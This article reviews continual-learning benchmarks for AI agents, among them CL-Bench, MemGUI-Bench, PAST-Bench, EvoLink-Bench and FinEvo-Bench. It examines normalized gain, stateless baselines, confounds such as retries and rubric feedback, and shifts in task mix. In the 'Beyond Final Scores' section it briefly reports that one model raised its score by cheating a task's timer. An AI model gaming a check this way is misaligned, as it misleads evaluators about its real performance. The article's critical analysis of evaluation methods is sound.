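Two authors checked each sequence. Two or three domain experts then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps was reusable later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review. The experts judged written specifications, so their reviews are informed opinion that the sequences are learnable. Measurements of how fast people learn them would be stronger evidence, and according to the benchmark's website, that work is still in progress for some of the tasks.

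Two of the sequences meet the conditions less well than the others. The 19 bug fixes come from public projects through SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark, so a base model may have seen them in training. In the cohort studies, the agent gets no score between datasets and has to learn from whether the studies agree with one another. The tested agents learned least on the cohort studies, and Asawa said in his talk that it's hard to expect learning without feedback.

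### Gain as a share of headroom

Profit per hand and bits of information have different scales, so CL-Bench divides the average gain on each sequence by the agent's headroom before averaging across sequences:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

This formula is older than language models. Physics teachers used it to compare classes that started a course with different test scores. It has an intuitive meaning for success rates, where it is the share of failures that experience removed. But quite different results can look alike, and similar changes can look very different:

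| Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −1.00 |

The agent in the top row improved four times as much as the one below it but has the same normalized gain. The bottom row shows a five-point loss, as large as the gain in the row above, but its normalized value is four times as large in magnitude. Normalized gain can't exceed 1 and has no lower limit. An agent that gets 0.25 on five sequences and −1.00 on a sixth, where it was already near the ceiling, averages 0.04.

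The maximum is also a problem, because a learner can't reach it. On the database task, a score of 1.0 requires answering every question correctly with no exploratory queries, including the first question, before the agent knows any table names. On the spectrum task, the maximum requires listing all 13 channels from the first scan, although some are silent for the first 60 scans. The poker maximum is the score of a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. So a normalized gain of 25% doesn't mean that a perfect learner would have learned four times as much.

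An agent's gain also depends on its baseline. CL-Bench compares each agent with itself, which is the right way to find out whether experience helped that agent, but an agent that does badly without its memory has more to gain. GPT-5.4 played the poker sequence with five different harnesses. With the memory wiped before every hand, its total profit ranged from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets). OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the lowest baseline and made 85.0 with its memory on, a gain of 20.5. The plain GPT-5.4 agent made 133.6 with no memory. Experience may have helped Codex, but the plain agent is still the better choice for playing poker.

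CL-Bench therefore reports a second score, *normalized reward*. It has the same form, but uses the plain GPT-5.4 agent's stateless score in place of each agent's own baseline. Normalized reward measures level. A negative value means that the agent, even with its experience, did worse than GPT-5.4 starting afresh each time.

On the spectrum task, the choice of baseline makes no difference because all twelve agents tested have almost exactly the same stateless total, 19.76 out of 90. An agent without memory can report only the signals it currently observes, and a better model doesn't help with silent channels, so the headroom condition works as intended. Gain and reward therefore rank the agents identically.

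### Reading the leaderboard

These are nine of the twelve results in the paper, in percent, with 95% intervals. The "full context" agent keeps the whole conversation. The notepad agent rewrites a page of notes as it goes, and Mem0 extracts short memories and looks up the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of separate entries, as described earlier. The cost is for one pass through all six sequences.

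| Agent | Base model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
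| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |

(GPT-5.4 with full context has the same reward and gain because its own stateless score is the reference for everybody's reward.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation leads on both measures. Its 25.4% normalized gain is an average across six tasks. The totals that Asawa and colleagues publish for each sequence imply gains of 71% on sales prediction, between 23% and 25% on the spectrum, codebase and database tasks, 7% on the cohort studies and 3% at poker. The 12 sales forecasts count as much as the 120 poker hands and contribute almost half of the average. Without the forecasts, the average would be about 16%.

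No memory system that Asawa and colleagues tested did better than plain full context, but Mem0 did about as well. Their conclusion that full context outperforms dedicated memory systems therefore holds for only some of the comparisons. They tested Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4, so the fair comparison is with full context on the same model. There, full context's gain of 20.1% is clearly higher than the notepad's 7.8% and ACE's 8.6%, but no different from Mem0's 20.2%. Full context's reward is higher than Mem0's, 20.1% against 15.1%, but the intervals overlap heavily.

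The two notepad agents rank differently by gain and by reward. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad has the higher gain (18.2% against 7.8%), but GPT-5.4 with a notepad has the higher reward (8.0% against 3.5%). A buyer's choice between them would depend on which score they used.

Most of this disagreement comes from the cohort studies, one of the six sequences, where no agent learned much. A score of zero there matches a crude forecast that gives every patient group the study's average survival, and the maximum is about 3.2 bits over the 20 datasets. Sonnet scored −1.58 with its notepad wiped and −0.78 with its notes, which is still worse than the crude forecast but counts as a gain of 16%. GPT-5.4 scored 1.38 without notes and 0.48 with them, a normalized gain of −48%, yet it still finished well ahead of Sonnet. The difference between the two agents' overall gains comes almost entirely from this sequence.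 Without it, their gains are nearly equal, at 18.6% for Sonnet and 19.0% for GPT-5.4, and Sonnet has the higher reward, at 20.0% compared with 14.2%.

The disagreement is also missing from the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues keep online, where Sonnet with a notepad leads GPT-5.4 on both reward (13.2% to 10.4%) and gain (18.2% to 15.6%). Full-context Opus 4.7 has 18.3% reward there, compared with 10.2% in the paper. The costs and the spectrum results match the paper's, so the leaderboard probably uses the same runs but averages them differently. Anyone who quotes a CL-Bench figure should state whether it comes from the paper or the leaderboard.

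The elaborate systems look worse once cost is considered. ACE is the most expensive agent, at $62.8 per pass, and has one of the lowest gains. Gemini 3 Flash with full context costs $7.6 per pass and gains 16.4%, about twice ACE's gain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a partial exception. It gained 44% on the database, well above any full-context agent, but cost more than full context with the same model. These costs cover only the stateful runs, and measuring the gain also requires paying for a stateless baseline.

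The intervals are wide. GPT-5.4 with full context could plausibly have a gain anywhere from 11% to 29%, which covers most of the gains in the table. Asawa and colleagues ran each sequence five times with most agents, shuffling the tasks within each stage where the design allowed it. They ran each stateless baseline only once, because the order of tasks can't affect an agent without memory. But a language model can still give different answers to the same question on different attempts. The intervals on gain leave out this variation in the baseline, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

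The sequences are also short, from 12 to 120 tasks. This favours full context, because 40 database questions fill far less of a context window than a year of work would. In his talk, Asawa said the sequences were short because of the cost of evaluation. He also asked whether full context would do worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks, which the leaderboard doesn't test.

### Stability and plasticity

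Two agents with the same gain may have learned differently. One might adapt quickly to current conditions but retain little when they change, while another might adapt slowly but retain more. Researchers call the ability to take in new information *plasticity* and the ability to keep using old information *stability*. CL-Bench tries to measure both by splitting normalized gain into two parts.

The split relies on the stages within each sequence. The database has two stages, before and after the migration, and poker has five, with one opponent at a time. The gain on the first task of each stage counts as stability, because the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. The gain on all other tasks counts as plasticity. For each group of tasks,

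component = (share of tasks in the group) × (stateful − stateless within the group) / (maximum − stateless over the whole sequence)

and the two components add up to the normalized gain.

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while full context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure within a stage.

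The formula measures less than the labels "stability" and "plasticity" suggest. In the database sequence, only questions 1 and 21 start a stage, and the agent has no experience at question 1, so stability depends only on question 21. Suppose an agent's stateless score is 0.2 on every question, and from question 2 onwards it has perfect memory and scores 1.0, even right after the migration. Its stability would be 2.5% and its plasticity 95%. Most of that difference comes from the number of stages in the schedule.

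Asawa and colleagues illustrate the split with the spectrum task, where they report a stability of 13.5% for full-context Opus 4.7. Only three of the 90 scans begin a stage, so stability on that task can't exceed about 4.3% under their formula. The reported 13.5% must therefore be on a different scale.

This kind of stability measures whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, which is closer to forward transfer than to the opposite of forgetting as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the word. A benchmark can detect forgetting only if a sequence returns to something the agent already learned. In CL-Bench, only the poker sequence is built to do this, with one opponent coming back at hand 51 and another at hand 96. Even there, only the first hand after each return counts towards stability. The next nine hands count towards plasticity, even if the agent plays them well because it remembers the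 old opponent.

The transcripts show more about what goes wrong. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York and predicted flat sales for the next five years. A year later it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed. It had years of sales history but was reacting to the latest score.

### Why the figures can't be compared

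Other benchmarks use the same words for different measurements. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from professional work. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. The agent keeps its notes throughout. The benchmark's main score is the share of all 600 assignments passed. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

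Those figures alone are little evidence of learning. An agent that never learned and had a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would also pass about 47% of all assignments, because after a failure it can't attempt the rest of the ladder. It would complete about 25% of the ladders. The completion rate can't show whether the real agent learned a lot while the assignments got harder or learned nothing.

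*Continual Learning Exam* also reports a median gain of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. This is the difference between letting the agent submit each assignment once and giving it a diagnosis after a failure, with the option to submit a second time. The 5.3 points therefore include the benefit of another try at the same assignment. They would not count as gain in CL-Bench's terms, because the agent keeps its notes in both conditions, so neither is a stateless baseline.

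*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) borrows CL-Bench's tasks but measures gain differently. Whichever memory method it is testing, it subtracts the score of a plain stateless agent with the same base model. This shared baseline is better for choosing between methods, while an agent's own baseline is better for finding out whether its experience helped. The choice can change the sign of the result, as with Codex on the poker task, where the gain is 20.5 with one baseline and −48.6 with the other. *Routed Continual Learning* also mixes the tasks into one stream, adds tasks from another benchmark, and warns that its figures are not strictly comparable with earlier CL-Bench averages.

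Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measure the effects of individual pieces of an agent's stored knowledge, which a single gain figure hides. They split the knowledge into separate claims, remove one at a time, and compare the scores on later tasks with and without it. They count a claim as harmful if the 95% interval for its effect lies entirely below zero. On three CL-Bench sequences, between 12% and 33% of the claims stored by four existing systems were harmful, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. A small overall gain can therefore combine the effects of many useful claims and a good number of harmful ones, and removing the harmful ones might help more than adding new ones.

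Different definitions of improvement can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent's score rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 over a stream, averaging 0.60. Its stateless baseline scores 0.50 throughout, a reference model without memory scores 0.40, and the maximum is 1.0. The agent's level is 0.60, its gain is 0.10, and its normalized gain is 0.20, or 0.33 when measured against the reference model. Its improvement from the start of the stream to the end is 0.20. All five numbers are correct, and a paper could present any of them as how much the agent improved.

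Asawa offered to bet in his talk that any three recent papers on continual learning would evaluate it in almost completely different ways. He also doubts that any single number is enough, so CL-Bench reports reward, gain and cost together. Until researchers agree on definitions, testers can help readers most by publishing the stateful and stateless scores for each sequence, the assumed maximum, and the reference agent, so that readers can compute whichever measure they need. Asawa and colleagues published these totals, and people outside the project needed them to trace the disagreement between the two notepad agents' results to the cohort studies.

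## Showing that experience caused the gain

A gain over the stateless baseline doesn't show that the agent used anything it had learned. Switching persistent state on usually gives the agent several other things at the same time, and any of them can raise the score:

| What else the agent gets | How it can raise the score | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | The agent can reason and check for longer | Give both agents the same budget of tokens, tool calls and time |
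| More attempts | A second try can succeed by luck | Give both agents the same number of tries |
| A longer prompt | Extra text may make the model work more carefully, whatever the text is about | Replace the notes with equally long notes from unrelated tasks |
| Format examples | Old transcripts show what an acceptable answer looks like | Give the stateless agent one fixed example |
| The act of writing notes | Writing things down during a task can help with that task | Let the stateless agent write notes, then delete them before the next task |
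| Knowledge of the true outcome | Feedback reveals which answers the grader accepts | Withhold the feedback and let the agent judge its own work |

Notes from unrelated tasks can distract the agent, so real notes might beat them only because the unrelated ones lowered its score. A third run with no notes shows whether this happened. Unrelated notes from the same benchmark still show the answer format, so they control for both format and prompt length.

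Researchers also need to define what counts toward an agent's budget. Reflecting after submitting an answer can't improve that answer, but it still uses resources. Giving agents equal budgets during the task tests whether the notes helped, while giving them equal total budgets, including reflection, tests whether the memory was worth the resources it used. Jiang argues that researchers can't test whether self-improvement caused a gain without running the same system on the same budget with self-improvement switched off.

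Feedback about the true outcome differs from the other items because improving through feedback still counts as learning. Withholding it shows how much of the gain depends on information the agent may not have once deployed.

### Dividing a 12-point gain

Suppose an agent with memory solves 62 of 100 tasks and its stateless baseline solves 50 (the numbers are invented). The agent with memory also gets a second try at each task, and its notes include correctly formatted answers. The tester gives these advantages to the stateless agent one at a time. It solves 54 tasks with a second try, and 59 when it also gets a fixed example of a correctly formatted answer. Of the 12-point gain, 4 points therefore come from retries and 5 from format help, and the remaining 3 can be credited to experience.

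If the tester adds the format example first, the stateless agent solves 57 tasks, and the second try again brings it to 59. The same runs now give a different division:

| Order of the controls | Retries | Format help | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try, then format example | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Format example, then second try | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The division changes with the order of the controls because either advantage alone would fix two of the tasks, and that improvement is attributed to whichever control comes first. On those two tasks, the agent knows the answer but leaves out a required code block, which it includes if it sees an example or tries again.

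The share credited to experience also depends on the order. Experience comes last in both orders, so it gets credit only for the tasks that nothing else could fix. Suppose the lessons in the notes would also have fixed the two overlapping tasks. A tester who gave the stateless agent those lessons first, without the format examples and with only one try, would credit experience with 5 points instead of 3.

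No order of adding components is the correct one, so a paper should publish the score for each combination tested. To decide whether to use a memory system, it makes sense to add simpler alternatives first, such as a second try or a format example, because these don't require a memory system.

### Equal tries and equal budgets

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemGUI-Bench*, tested phone agents that operate Android apps by tapping and typing. The benchmark has 128 tasks in 26 apps, and most of them require the agent to carry information from one screen or app to another. Each agent gets up to three attempts at a task. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which reports its own tests on the benchmark, explains that a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

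Agent-S2, which has a long-term memory, solved 27.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 49.2% within three. Liu and colleagues attribute this 21.9-point improvement to its memory. But in their results, two agents without long-term memory also improved through retries alone. M3A gained 14.9 points, from 32.8% to 47.7%, and T3A gained 19.5 points, from 22.7% to 42.2%, almost as much as Agent-S2.

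A better test removes Agent-S2's long-term memory but still allows it three attempts. On a subset of 40 tasks, removing the memory lowered the success rate within three attempts from 45.0% to 25.0%. This is good evidence that the memory helps, though the difference is only eight tasks.

It is less clear that the memory helped the agent learn from its failed attempts. Without the memory, the success rate on the first attempt also fell, from 27.5% to 17.5%. Retries added 17.5 points with the memory and 7.5 without it, so about 10 of the 20 points came from doing better on retries. The other 10 came from the first attempt, before the agent had failed at the task. Notes from other tasks could explain them, as could chance or some other effect of removing the memory.

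The token budget also affects the comparison. Agent-S2 processes about 41,760 tokens per step, and M3A about 12,960. When Liu and colleagues limited the tokens for each attempt, Agent-S2's success rate within three attempts fell from 49.2% to zero, while M3A's fell from 47.7% to 21.9%. Agent-S2 scored zero mostly because the limit was too tight for it to finish anything. Results at several budgets would show when its memory starts to help enough to justify the tokens it uses.

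### Switching retained experience on and off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants that keep memories and skills between sessions. It has 26 scenarios with 204 episodes. In a typical scenario, the user states a preference or teaches a procedure in an early session, and the agent must use it in a later session without being told again. The harness clears the conversation between sessions, so the information carries over only if the agent saved it or the benchmark stored it for the agent.

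Xue and colleagues run each test episode twice, with the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed, but the agent can read information from earlier episodes in only one of the runs. Control episodes remove that information, add similar but irrelevant information, or offer an outdated memory or the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues accept a gain only if it is larger than these controls could produce.

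With one harness, Hermes, retained experience raised the scores of all seven base models by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were largest when the agent had to remember a fact (0.23 to 0.37) and smaller when it had to repeat a procedure (0.03 to 0.19). An agent can't guess a preference that the user mentioned only in a deleted conversation, so a working memory should produce a large gain on facts, and that gain is weak evidence that the agent became better at anything else.

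The benchmark also checks the agent's records for evidence that it saved the right information and then read it. Hermes scored higher on this check than another harness, nanobot (0.64 against 0.57), although both had the same overall gain of 0.13 with the same base model. Xue and colleagues say that even such evidence shows only that the records are consistent with experience having caused the gain. They suggest deleting or corrupting one saved item and running the later task again, which is close to what Huang and Ma did with individual claims on CL-Bench.

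Switching memory off can also damage the baseline if the harness was designed around memory. Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that stops it from answering some questions until it has consulted its stored records. The gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the highest of any version they tested with that base model, even though the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38, probably because the rule sends the agent to look for records that aren't there. This is another reason to report level alongside gain.

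### Retained files, saved lessons and a placebo

A plain on-off comparison lumps together everything the agent keeps. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three conditions. *Reset* wipes the agent's state and workspace before each task. *Frozen* keeps the files and earlier context but turns off any procedure for learning after a task. *Evolving* keeps everything and leaves that procedure on. Frozen minus Reset shows the effect of retained state, and Evolving minus Frozen should show the effect of the learning procedure. Some tasks test facts and rules, and others test capabilities such as coding or data analysis.

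In every condition, the agent can submit up to three answers per task, with feedback after a failure. Chen and colleagues can therefore count tasks passed on the first submission separately from those passed after feedback. With the base model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent passed 59.7% of attempted tasks on the first submission, and later submissions added 6.7 points. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 68.5% and 6.0 points. Only about a quarter of retried tasks eventually passed (24.75% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 27.63% with GLM-5.3).

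Retained state helped much more with facts than with capabilities. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the coding agent OpenCode rose from 45.3 without retained state (the Reset condition) to 81.7 with it on the fact tasks, but only from 57.00 to 57.07 on the capability tasks. The rise on fact tasks needs some caution, because Codex scored 81.2 on them with the same base model and no retained state. Something other than missing information probably lowered OpenCode's score in the Reset condition.

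The effect of the learning procedures is much harder to see. Some of the harnesses have no such procedure, so for them the Frozen and Evolving conditions should be equivalent. These are the results on capability tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Harness | Saves lessons after a task? | Frozen | Evolving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | No | 72.92 | 80.63 | +7.71 |
| OpenCode | No | 58.30 | 64.30 | +6.00 |
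| Hermes | It can, but the records show no change | 51.13 | 64.98 | +13.85 |
| Prime Agent | Yes | 52.58 | 67.35 | +14.77 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | Yes | 55.41 | 56.64 | +1.23 |

DeepSeek Harness improved by 7.7 points even though it had no learning procedure to switch on. Hermes improved by almost 14 points with no recorded change to its saved lessons, so Prime Agent's 14.8-point gain looks much less impressive. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode's score fell by 3.9 points between the same two conditions. The runs used several versions of the software and were not guaranteed equal budgets, and Chen and colleagues say that the differences between them are not causal estimates. The harnesses with no learning procedure served as an unplanned placebo, and tests of this kind would benefit from including one deliberately.

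### Learning the work or learning the marking scheme

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains from paired comparisons. The benchmark has 120 tasks based on real financial cases, six for each of 20 kinds of work, such as analysing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. The six cases require the same professional procedure but have different files and conclusions. The tasks arrive in three shuffled orders, and a control agent with the same base model, Qwen3.7-Max, does each task with its state wiped. Four harnesses gained 9.33 to 19.37 points out of 100.

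Extra computation during the task is unlikely to explain this. Claude Code used about 163,000 tokens per task with its experience and 141,000 without it. It spent another 602,000 tokens per task on reflection, but only after submitting its report. For the same total cost, though, the control agent could have written several reports and compared them, and a buyer would care how the two approaches compare.

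The feedback is a more serious problem. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 marks each report using an expert's rubric, and its feedback to the agent identifies the deficiencies that lost points. All six cases of one kind share the same rubric, so an agent that saves this feedback gradually learns the marking scheme for later cases. The control agent never receives it. The judge's marks agreed very closely with a human expert's, but the expert was applying the same rubric, so the agreement doesn't address this problem.

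Two of the benchmark's own comparisons help separate professional skill from knowledge of the rubric. In the first, Deng and colleagues gave Claude Code a fixed procedure based on an expert's workflow, with no learning. Its score rose from 71.58 to 86.67, compared with 89.47 for the version that learned from experience. Good written instructions therefore produced a gain of 15.1 points, compared with 17.9 for learning from experience. In the second, a version that could save only skills, with no other memory, scored higher than both, at 93.71.

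In the second comparison, the agent received a complete reference answer after each task instead of the judge's diagnosis. This lowered Claude Code's score by 6.38 points, to about 83.1. The agent still learned a good deal from the reference answers, but it beat the expert's fixed procedure only when the feedback came from the rubric. Deng and colleagues point out that a diagnosis specifies exactly what the agent should change. A control agent that could read the rubric before starting would show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the grading criteria.

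Experience may also appear to help more than it does because the agents choose when to use it. Claude Code scored 91.82 on the tasks where it consulted its stored experience and 83.29 on the others, but even the lower score was 11.7 points above the control's average. If the agent used no experience on those other tasks, they were probably easier. The paired design makes it possible to compare the agent with its control on just the tasks where the agent consulted nothing. The two should score about the same there, and any remaining gap must have a cause other than experience.

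One set of results is hard to explain. Letta, another of the harnesses, averaged about 95.8 when it started each group of six cases with an empty memory. Its first case in each group should score about the same as the control, which averaged 73.8, so the other five would have to average slightly more than 100 out of 100. Either Letta scored much higher than the control on the first cases for some reason other than experience, or one of the published figures is wrong.

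### Improvement within a task and across tasks

An agent can learn a lot during a task that takes hours, but this knowledge may be useless on the next task. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured improvement within a task separately from improvement from one task to the next. They gave seven models AI research tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours, such as making a program run faster. The agent starts with a working but poor solution and repeatedly improves it, and an automatic checker scores the result from 0 to 1.

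To test whether experience caused improvement within a task, Li and colleagues stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. One agent kept everything it had learned, while the other started with the same half-finished program but without the conversation, the notes or the comments in the code. They compared the next version each agent saved, because with more time the second agent could rediscover what it had lost. On 32 tasks, retained experience raised the average score of six of the seven models, by up to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, and lowered that of the seventh, Kimi-K2.7-Code, by 0.013.

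To measure improvement across tasks, the benchmark had each model write a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then use it on different tasks of the same type (19 tasks, three runs each). DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.093 and GPT-5.5 gained 0.063, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 0.001. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that gained the most within a task, but it lost 0.017 across tasks. An agent that uses its own notes well during a long task may still have no lessons that help with the next one.

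The gains across tasks may be overstated because of how Li and colleagues chose the 19 tasks. They kept tasks on which every model had room to improve in the original runs, then used those same runs as the baseline. Some of the original scores were probably low by chance and would have risen in a second set of runs even without lessons. Using new runs without lessons as the baseline would remove this effect.

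Longer prompts are a less likely explanation for the gain. GLM-5.2 improved with its own lessons but lost the benefit when it used lessons written by LongCat-2.0. If any page of advice made a model more careful, both sets of lessons should have helped.

The averages also hide very different outcomes. Kimi-K2.7-Code had a small average loss within tasks, but it improved on 17 tasks and got worse on 10, and a few unfinished programs that scored zero lowered its average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain across tasks may come mostly from avoiding scores of zero. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores from zero to about 0.41 each would account for the entire gain. Its lessons stressed checking the constraints and undoing bad changes, so a fixed instruction to do the same might have worked as well.

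Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to store and reuse earlier results. It spent six rounds applying this to a problem whose inputs were mostly unique, where it only added work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best-of-three score rose by 0.62 on one task because the model found a way to cheat the timer. That task adds about 0.033 to its average over 19 tasks, yet the average rose by only 0.003, so its best scores on the other 18 tasks fell by about 0.03 on average. Readers would learn much more from the change on each task than from the mean.

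### Replaying successes requires a judge of success

Many memory systems save only successful transcripts. LifelongAgentBench can do this because it grades every task automatically, but a deployed agent usually has no grader. Users may report some errors, but a user who says nothing might not have noticed the mistake yet. The agent then has to rely on its own judgement or another model's.

Even a fairly good judge can let many failures into the memory. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 80% of successes and 80% of failures (again, the numbers are invented). If the agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, the system saves 64 real successes and 4 failures, so about 6% of the saved examples are wrong. If the agent solves only 20, the system saves 16 real successes and 16 failures, so half are wrong. The saved examples are therefore less reliable on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

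Real judges make errors on this scale. The judge that Liu and colleagues used for phone tasks had a precision of 82.5% on their benchmark, so more than one in six of the runs it marked as successful had failed. A version that cost about three times as much reached 92.4%. ReasoningBank tolerated errors of this size, but a system that replays whole transcripts as examples to copy could be more sensitive to them.

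A tester can measure this by running the stream twice, first saving the transcripts that the grader confirms, then saving those that the agent's own judge approves. The second run better estimates the gain for an agent that will work without a grader.

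## Separating learning from changes in the tasks

A stateless baseline on the same tasks shows how much an agent gains from its experience. Many claims of improvement have no such baseline and are based on one agent's scores at two different times. If the tasks changed in between, the scores can rise or fall without any learning or forgetting.

Suppose an agent that never learns solves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. In January, 30% of its tasks are easy, so it solves 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% overall. By June, 70% are easy and it solves 65%. Its score has risen by 20 percentage points only because more of its tasks are easy.

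Another agent starts with the same abilities, but its tasks shift the opposite way, from 70% easy to 30% easy. Over the same months it improves by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall score falls by 10 points, from 65% to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

If the tester knows each task's type, a formula can separate the two effects:

change = Σ(*w*₂ − *w*₁)*p*₁ + Σ*w*₂(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Here *w* is a task type's share of all tasks, *p* is the agent's success rate on that type, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later periods. The first sum is the effect of the change in mix at the old success rates. The second is the change in success within each type, weighted by the new mix. For the agent that never learned, the first sum is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.20 and the second is zero. For the agent that improved, the first sum is −0.20 and the second is +0.10, which together give the observed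 fall of 0.10. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

Another version of the formula uses the new success rates in the first sum and the old mix in the second. The two versions disagree when the agent improves more on some types of task than on others. Suppose the share of easy tasks rises from 30% to 70%, while the agent's success rate rises from 80% to 100% on easy tasks and stays at 30% on hard ones. Its score rises from 45% to 79%. The formula above attributes 20 points of the gain to the change in mix and 14 to better performance, while the other version attributes 28 and 6. Both are correct, because the improvement raises the score by 14 points on June's mix of tasks and by 6 on January's. Publishing each type's share and success rate lets readers calculate either version.

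The second sum reflects learning and anything else that changes the success rate within a type, such as a better base model or harder tasks under the same label. Subtracting the change in a stateless baseline run in both periods removes most of these other effects. If success within types rose by 10 points for the agent and by 7 for its baseline, only 3 points can come from experience.

### Where shifts come from

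The mix of tasks can change a lot in a short time. In *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a stream of 5,075 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The questions come from 17 days in February 2026 and are ordered by when their outcomes became known. The share of questions with nearly even odds rose from 14% in the first quarter of the stream to 66% in the third.

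Even a fixed rule would score differently on these two quarters. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that always bets on the favourite. It was right 99% of the time when market prices gave the favourite at least a 90% chance, but only 52% of the time when they gave it a 50% to 70% chance. Its score should therefore fall as close contests become more common, even though a fixed rule can't forget anything.

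Tasks can change in difficulty while the mix of task types appears to stay the same. Users who see an agent handle simple refunds may start sending it disputed ones, and both will appear in the log as refunds. The harder cases would then show up in the formula's result as a decline in the agent's ability.

Websites and software change too. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, had to drop tasks from a business-software benchmark because website updates had made them invalid. Such updates can also make an agent's saved notes wrong.

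A provider can also replace the model behind a product name without telling its customers, which can affect both the agent and any grader that uses a language model. If the grader marks old answers differently when a tester resubmits them, it has changed or is inconsistent. If its marks stay the same but a stateless agent suddenly does better on an old set of tasks, the agent's base model has probably changed. Testers can avoid the problem by using a fixed, dated version of each model where providers offer one.

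Finally, an agent can change its own environment. One that tidies a messy database in its first week will find later questions easier, even if it remembers nothing. A stateless copy would benefit just as much from the tidying, so comparing the two in the tidied database removes this effect. Comparing the agent with a copy that works in the original, untidied database would count the tidying as learning.

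### The hidden order in WebArena

Researchers usually run the tasks of WebArena, the web-navigation benchmark, in the order of their identification numbers. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent without memory along three default task sequences. In two of them, the rate began at around 75% and dropped below 40% after task 150. They suggest that the people who wrote the benchmarks started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. Because the agent had no memory, it would be a mistake to read these plots as learning curves and conclude that it lost almost half its ability.

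The plots come from a re-evaluation of Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons. Ye and colleagues tested both on WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, performed the tasks and wrote the memories. After each task, the memory system received the benchmark's grade rather than another model's estimate, which removes one source of bad lessons.

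They ran every setting three times in the default order. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, they added two random orders, again with three runs each. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
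| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07, so a small real gain is plausible but unproven. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost about 4.5 points.

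The loss did not appear on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in all three orders. On WebArena, two of the six task groups, those on a shopping site and those on GitLab (a site for managing code), accounted for more than four fifths of ReasoningBank's drop from the default order to either shuffle.

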